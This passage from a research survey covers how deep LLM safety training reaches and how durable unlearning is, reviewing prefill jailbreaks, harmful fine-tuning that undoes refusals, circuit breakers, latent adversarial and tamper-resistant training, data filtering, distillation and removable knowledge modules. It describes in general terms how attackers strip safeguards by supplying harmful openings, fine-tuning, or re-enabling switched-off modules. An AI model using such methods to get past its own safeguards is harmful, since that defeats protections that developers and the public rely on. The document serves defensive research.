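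A different explanation comes from Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. They argue that early tokens receive stronger training signals because they influence everything after them, while the signal for later tokens has to pass through a longer context and weakens. They looked for tokens that the base model still preferred more strongly than the safety-trained model did. Most were line breaks, brackets and other formatting, with few explicitly harmful words. What safety training leaves unfinished late in a reply is therefore not simply a list of hidden dangerous answers. (The two models they compared came from slightly different Llama releases, which may account for some of the formatting.)

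### Making safety training reach further

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When they supplied the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful reply, the original model continued harmfully 42–57% of the time and the new one 3–5%. The new model also stayed safer than the original after fine-tuning on harmless data, but harmful fine-tuning could still undo its safety training, even though that training reached further into the reply.

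They had more success against fine-tuning by penalizing changes to the first five tokens of the model's replies. After training on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies 4.6% of the time with the penalty and 88.9% without it. Only whoever runs the fine-tuning can apply the penalty, so it could help a company that fine-tunes models for its customers but can't protect weights that anyone can download.

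Bach and colleagues trained models to give less weight to the tokens that the base model still favoured. They tested each model with the beginning of a harmful reply already supplied and, separately, after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. Lower figures are better:

| Model | Harmful continuations, before and after the remedy | Harmfulness after ordinary fine-tuning, without and with the remedy |
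|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0%, 0.5% | 21.4%, 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1%, 14.8% | 25.3%, 12.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9%, 44.3% | 24.7%, 13.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1%, 16.4% | 10.7%, 4.7% |

The remedy improved both figures in every model. Before it was applied, Qwen-3-8B was the easiest to jailbreak with a supplied opening but the least affected by ordinary fine-tuning. Llama-2 was by far the hardest to jailbreak that way, yet fine-tuning weakened it about as much as it weakened the other two. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results suggest that a model's vulnerability to prompting is a poor predictor of its vulnerability to fine-tuning.

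*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) kept the DPO loss but changed the order of the training examples, starting with pairs where the model's own reply was already close to the safe one. Compared with standard DPO, this lowered the rate of harmful replies on unfamiliar tests by 13.6 percentage points and the success rate of five jailbreaks by 16.5 points, averaged over three model families. The paper also reports that the effect of safety training extended beyond the first few tokens.

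Token depth may not be the right target, though. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage could redirect a reply even after a long stretch of refusal, so a model also needs to recover from harmful text wherever it appears. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still concentrates training at a few positions, but places them in an assessment the model writes before its reply. The trained and untrained models differ most around the decision at the end of that assessment, then become similar again. *ShallowDefend* argues that concentrated changes are acceptable if the model can't easily skip them.

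### Possible to reverse, but not always cheap

Researchers can recover a missing answer by teaching it to the model again or, if the answer is only masked, by removing the mask. How much work removal takes depends on how the mask works. In Jain and colleagues' counting model, where the mask was small and localised, pruning a few neurons was enough. A mask spread over many layers, or one that training has made resistant to further fine-tuning, could take far more work to remove, in principle as much as teaching the knowledge from scratch.

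The fine-tuning method also greatly affects how much safety training is undone. Guo and colleagues repeated their experiment with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. After the same 100 harmless examples, the Qwen version that had given harmful replies 72.4% of the time did so only 0.1% of the time. With 5,000 examples, the rate was 21.2%. Both experiments started from the same safety-trained model, so examining its layers beforehand could not have predicted both results without accounting for the fine-tuning method.

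These percentages measure how often a judge considers a model's reply harmful, whether or not the reply is correct. A model that had lost its knowledge of the relevant chemistry could still stop refusing and give confident but wrong answers. Better evidence of masking comes from cases where the hidden material itself reappeared. Unlearned knowledge has returned after training on unrelated facts, and toxicity came back in GPT-2 when researchers edited its weights.

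If layerwise masking makes models fragile, then among models that refuse equally often, those with stronger traces should relapse sooner under the same fine-tuning. A fair test would use many models with ordinary training histories and record the lens readings before fine-tuning. It would count against the link if models without traces relapsed just as quickly, or if the readings didn't improve predictions based on the variety of the safety data and the token probabilities at the start of a reply. Removing the traces from a model while leaving its refusals unchanged would be more informative. If the model still relapsed at the same speed, the traces would be a by-product of its training history rather than a reason for its fragility.

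## Training meant to remove the knowledge itself

Fine-tuning can quickly undo a model's refusals if the hazardous knowledge is still in its weights, so some developers target the knowledge itself. Some change how a trained model processes hazardous text internally. Others control what the weights learn during pretraining, and this approach has resisted relearning far better in tests.

### Circuit breakers

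*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes a way to derail a model's computation when it begins to produce harmful text. Training compares the model's residual vector $h_\ell$ at chosen layers with the original model's vector for the same text:

$$\mathcal{L} = c_1 \operatorname{average}_{\text{harmful}} \max\big(0, \cos(h_\ell, h_\ell^{\text{original}})\big) + c_2 \operatorname{average}_{\text{harmless}} \|h_\ell - h_\ell^{\text{original}}\|$$

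The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ balance the two goals. On harmless text, the vectors have to stay close to the originals. On harmful text, the loss reaches zero once each vector is at right angles to its original. (RMU instead pushes all such vectors towards the same random target.)

The researchers gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the opening of a bomb-making reply and found that the model's internal vectors had changed as intended. They also often became much longer, although nothing in the loss rewards that.

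A vector can be at right angles to its original and still carry the same information. If training rotated every vector by 90 degrees, (3, 1) would become (−1, 3) and the loss on harmful text would be zero. But vectors that differed before would still differ, so a newly fitted probe could read them just as well. This may be why PIR still identified the correct option 90% of the time in a circuit-broken model.

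In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI applied circuit breakers at six layers of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons. This worked well, but fine-tuning the model on general Wikipedia text quickly made the circuit breakers ineffective. The same fine-tuning didn't improve the scores of models that had never been trained on the hazardous material, so the Wikipedia text hadn't taught the answers. Circuit breaking had therefore left the knowledge in the weights.

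### Training against simulated attacks

Latent adversarial training (LAT) looks for small changes to the internal vectors that would bring out the unwanted behaviour, then trains the weights to behave well despite them:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \operatorname{average}\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta;\, h_\ell + \delta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\delta$ is the change to the vector, $\epsilon$ limits its size, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is low when the output is safe. The search can activate knowledge that ordinary prompts do not. But the loss still depends only on the output, so training can lower it by making refusal more robust without removing the knowledge.

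*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas and Petrova, 2025) found that LAT reorganised Llama 2 7B's representation of refusal and made it more concentrated. The model became more resistant to ablation of a refusal direction taken from another model, but less resistant to ablation of its own. This suggests that LAT changed the refusal mechanism, but it doesn't show what happened to the underlying knowledge. When EleutherAI added LAT to circuit breaking, the results were similar overall, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid the combination too.

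Tamper-resistant training simulates attacks on the weights instead. In one method, TAR, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous material, then adjusts the original so that such fine-tuning achieves less. A model could keep the knowledge and still meet this objective by responding badly to fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap found greatly overactive neurons in TAR models, which fits this explanation. EleutherAI left TAR out of its comparison because the method is expensive and delicate. It also cited earlier researchers' findings that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

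### Suppressing selected features

In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026) try to be more selective. They pick out the sparse autoencoder features that are active on many more tokens in hazardous text than in harmless text, and whose total activation is also much higher there. They then fine-tune the model with a three-part loss that lowers these features' activations on hazardous text, keeps the vectors for harmless text close to the originals, and preserves fluent writing near the forbidden subject.

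These are their results for the biology part of WMDP in Llama-3.1-8B. A language model rated fluency from 0 to 2:

| Model | Hazardous biology | Harmless biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

CRISP lowered hazardous knowledge scores further than RMU and did less damage to the model's other abilities. When asked to continue a harmless sentence about viral replication, the RMU model wrote gibberish, while the CRISP model wrote sensible biology.

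This is good evidence that the method is precise but weak evidence that it erases knowledge. One of the suppressed features in Llama responds to viral infections in mammals and promotes words such as "virus". Suppressing that feature could stop the model from using its knowledge of viruses without removing any of that knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues call the method persistent because it changes the weights instead of intervening while the model runs, but their main results don't include a relearning test. They acknowledge that some of the information may remain and that whether the method resists extraction is an open question.

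Even complete removal of one fact may not be enough if the model can work it out from others. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still have the information that Arthur is the father of both. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, search for such supporting facts in the model's replies and, using the Jacobian lens, in its intermediate layers. The lens finds related names that the replies leave out. They then choose the set of facts $C$ that breaks every chain of inference at the lowest total cost:

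$$C^{*} = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} u(t)$$

where $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$. Suppose its confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father and 0.6 that he is Ginny's, and 0.8 and 0.7 for the same facts about their mother, Molly. The cheapest cut removes both facts about Ginny's parents, at a cost of 1.3. The developer then unlearns those facts along with the original one, using an existing method, so the result depends on whether that method erases facts or masks them.

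### Filtering the training data

A model that is never trained on hazardous material has nothing to unlearn. EleutherAI filters this material out of the training data in two stages. The first uses a list of key terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of those terms, over 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the rest and removes those it classifies as hazardous. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. The stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training set.

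EleutherAI trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the training data. The models trained on filtered data did about as well on general tests as the one trained on unfiltered data. But on hazardous biology questions, they scored no better than chance when they had to rate the wording of each answer separately.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking, with or without LAT. But 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms, since each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. EleutherAI thinks attackers might find the data harder to get than the compute. The WMDP texts and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, even though they are a fairly harmless substitute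 for dangerous material.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Filtering comes too late for a model that is already trained. In Lee and colleagues' earlier Korean experiment, a model trained from random weights to copy the oracle gained no head start in Korean. They then replaced the oracle with models trained to suppress Korean through ordinary unlearning. For each one, they trained a new model from random weights to match its output probabilities on pretraining text, a process called distillation. The new model learns only from the old one's outputs, so an ability that never affects those outputs shouldn't carry over.

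The distilled models relearned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned models they copied, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depends on how well the unlearned model suppresses the skill before it is copied. In the arithmetic version, a model unlearned with RMU still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for one unlearned with MaxEnt, and the copy of the RMU model was less resistant to relearning than the copy of the MaxEnt model.

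Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ scales it, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model to destroy. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.8 shrinks to 0.32 and receives noise scaled by 0.06. Higher values of $\alpha$ made the model harder to retrain but took more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

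Those results come from models with about 100 million parameters. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO also slowed the return of WMDP knowledge, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, because they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data.

### Knowledge in removable parts

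Filtering also depends on finding the hazardous documents. Gradient routing is less sensitive to missed documents. It directs what the model learns about a chosen subject into a reserved part of the network, which the developer deletes after training.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a version of this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. On articles labelled as biology, the model used all its weights to make predictions, but training changed only the reserved ones. On some of the other articles, the researchers switched off the reserved weights so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. They trained normally on the remaining articles, then set the reserved weights to zero.

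What the model learns from unlabelled biology text also tends to end up in the reserved weights, because those weights already specialise in biology. In a smaller model with Spanish as the unwanted subject, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only about as well as one trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of that number.

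They also measured how much fine-tuning each biology model needed to predict biology text as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia:

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything, then unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Biology articles filtered out | 325 | 85 million |
| Biology, medicine, chemistry and environment filtered out | 350 | 92 million |
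| Reserved weights deleted | 350 | 92 million |

All four models learned some biology from the fine-tuning itself, and the filtered models show how long that takes when most of the knowledge was never there. They serve as positive controls, cases of real absence that a good test for erasure should recognise. RMU's model needed about a seventh as much text, so it must have kept a great deal. The model with deleted weights took as long as the strictly filtered one, as it should if the deletion had removed the knowledge. (It was also slightly worse at predicting general text, by the equivalent of 5% less training, which may account for a little of its slowness.)

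Researchers can also use filtered models to detect when a test is misleading. EleutherAI optimised changes to its models' internal vectors on 32 questions, which raised the filtered models' scores on other multiple-choice questions by a surprising amount. The changes didn't help when the models ranked the wording of each answer separately, so the researchers suspect that they mostly improved the models' guessing. With an unlearned model, researchers could easily have mistaken the same gain for recovered knowledge.

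### One model with several switches

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, was developed at the company AE Studio with Anthropic. It adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every MLP block:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

The core block $E_1$ is always on, and the developer can switch each other module $E_i$ on ($m_i = 1$) or off ($m_i = 0$). Training on virology text always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the core. Training on general text occasionally switches on a random module so that the core works well with or without it.

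The team tested GRAM on children's stories, with four topics as the sensitive subjects. They scored each model by how much of a normal training run an ordinary model needs to predict the text equally well. A score of 0.78 therefore means that the model does as well as the ordinary one did 78% of the way through training. They then fine-tuned each model briefly on the removed topics. The last column shows how much of the remaining gap to the ordinary model's score of 1 the fine-tuning closed:

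| Method | Other stories | Removed topics | Same, after fine-tuning | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.961 | 0.780 | 0.870 | 41% |
| GRAM, module off | 0.938 | 0.766 | 0.855 | 38% |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.961 | 0.840 | 0.983 | 89% |

The filtered models score well above zero because most of what helps to predict a story about aliens also appears in other stories. Their score is therefore a useful comparison alongside the ordinary model's. GRAM's score stayed close to the filtered models' before and after fine-tuning, while MaxEnt's returned almost to the ordinary model's level after fine-tuning.

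GRAM also roughly matched filtering in an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language, and at other sizes up to 5 billion parameters. But the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens per subject, far fewer than in EleutherAI's tests. Larger models with a subject removed fell further behind ordinary models of the same size, but were still better at the removed subject than smaller models, as Roland and colleagues point out.

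One GRAM training run gives 16 combinations of the four modules, while five filtered models would need five runs. GRAM can also beat filtering when labels are incomplete. In a 400-million-parameter model with half the labels missing, the score on removed subjects, where lower is better, was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering.

The isolation depends on how often sensitive text updates the core. In the children's-story model, raising that frequency from 0% to 100% increased the score on removed topics after fine-tuning from 0.78 to 0.97, because more of the knowledge ended up in the core.

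The result is comparable to filtering only if the developer deletes the module. A module that is only switched off remains in the file, and anyone with the weights can switch it back on. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the work as preliminary, and the company has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

### What removal can't do

A model without a piece of knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. EleutherAI wrote 1,000 questions from abstracts of hazardous biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, because filtering had left their reading ability intact. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so combining it with filtering gave broader protection. None of the combinations withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and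 supplied the abstract.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for general tendencies. Details of how to modify a virus appear in relatively few documents, which a developer can find and remove. No comparable set of documents teaches a model to deceive or be biased. Deception mostly requires knowing the true answer and being able to give a different one, and both abilities have many harmless uses. EleutherAI tested another group's models, which were trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text, and found that they weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers hypothesize that filtering suits precise knowledge from a small part of the training data but not general tendencies.

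Some of the knowledge a developer might remove is also useful for safety. To warn someone who has taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a model needs the information that this dose is dangerous, which could also help someone plan a poisoning. Other researchers found that safety-trained models whose pretraining data had been filtered for harmful text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones, and speculated that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. With GRAM, a developer could keep the virology module for a vetted laboratory and delete it elsewhere, but this doesn't help when the same fact is both dangerous and protective for the same user.

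These pretraining experiments also stop before the models are trained to be chatbots. EleutherAI did no formal instruction training, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training would strengthen or weaken the separation between their modules.
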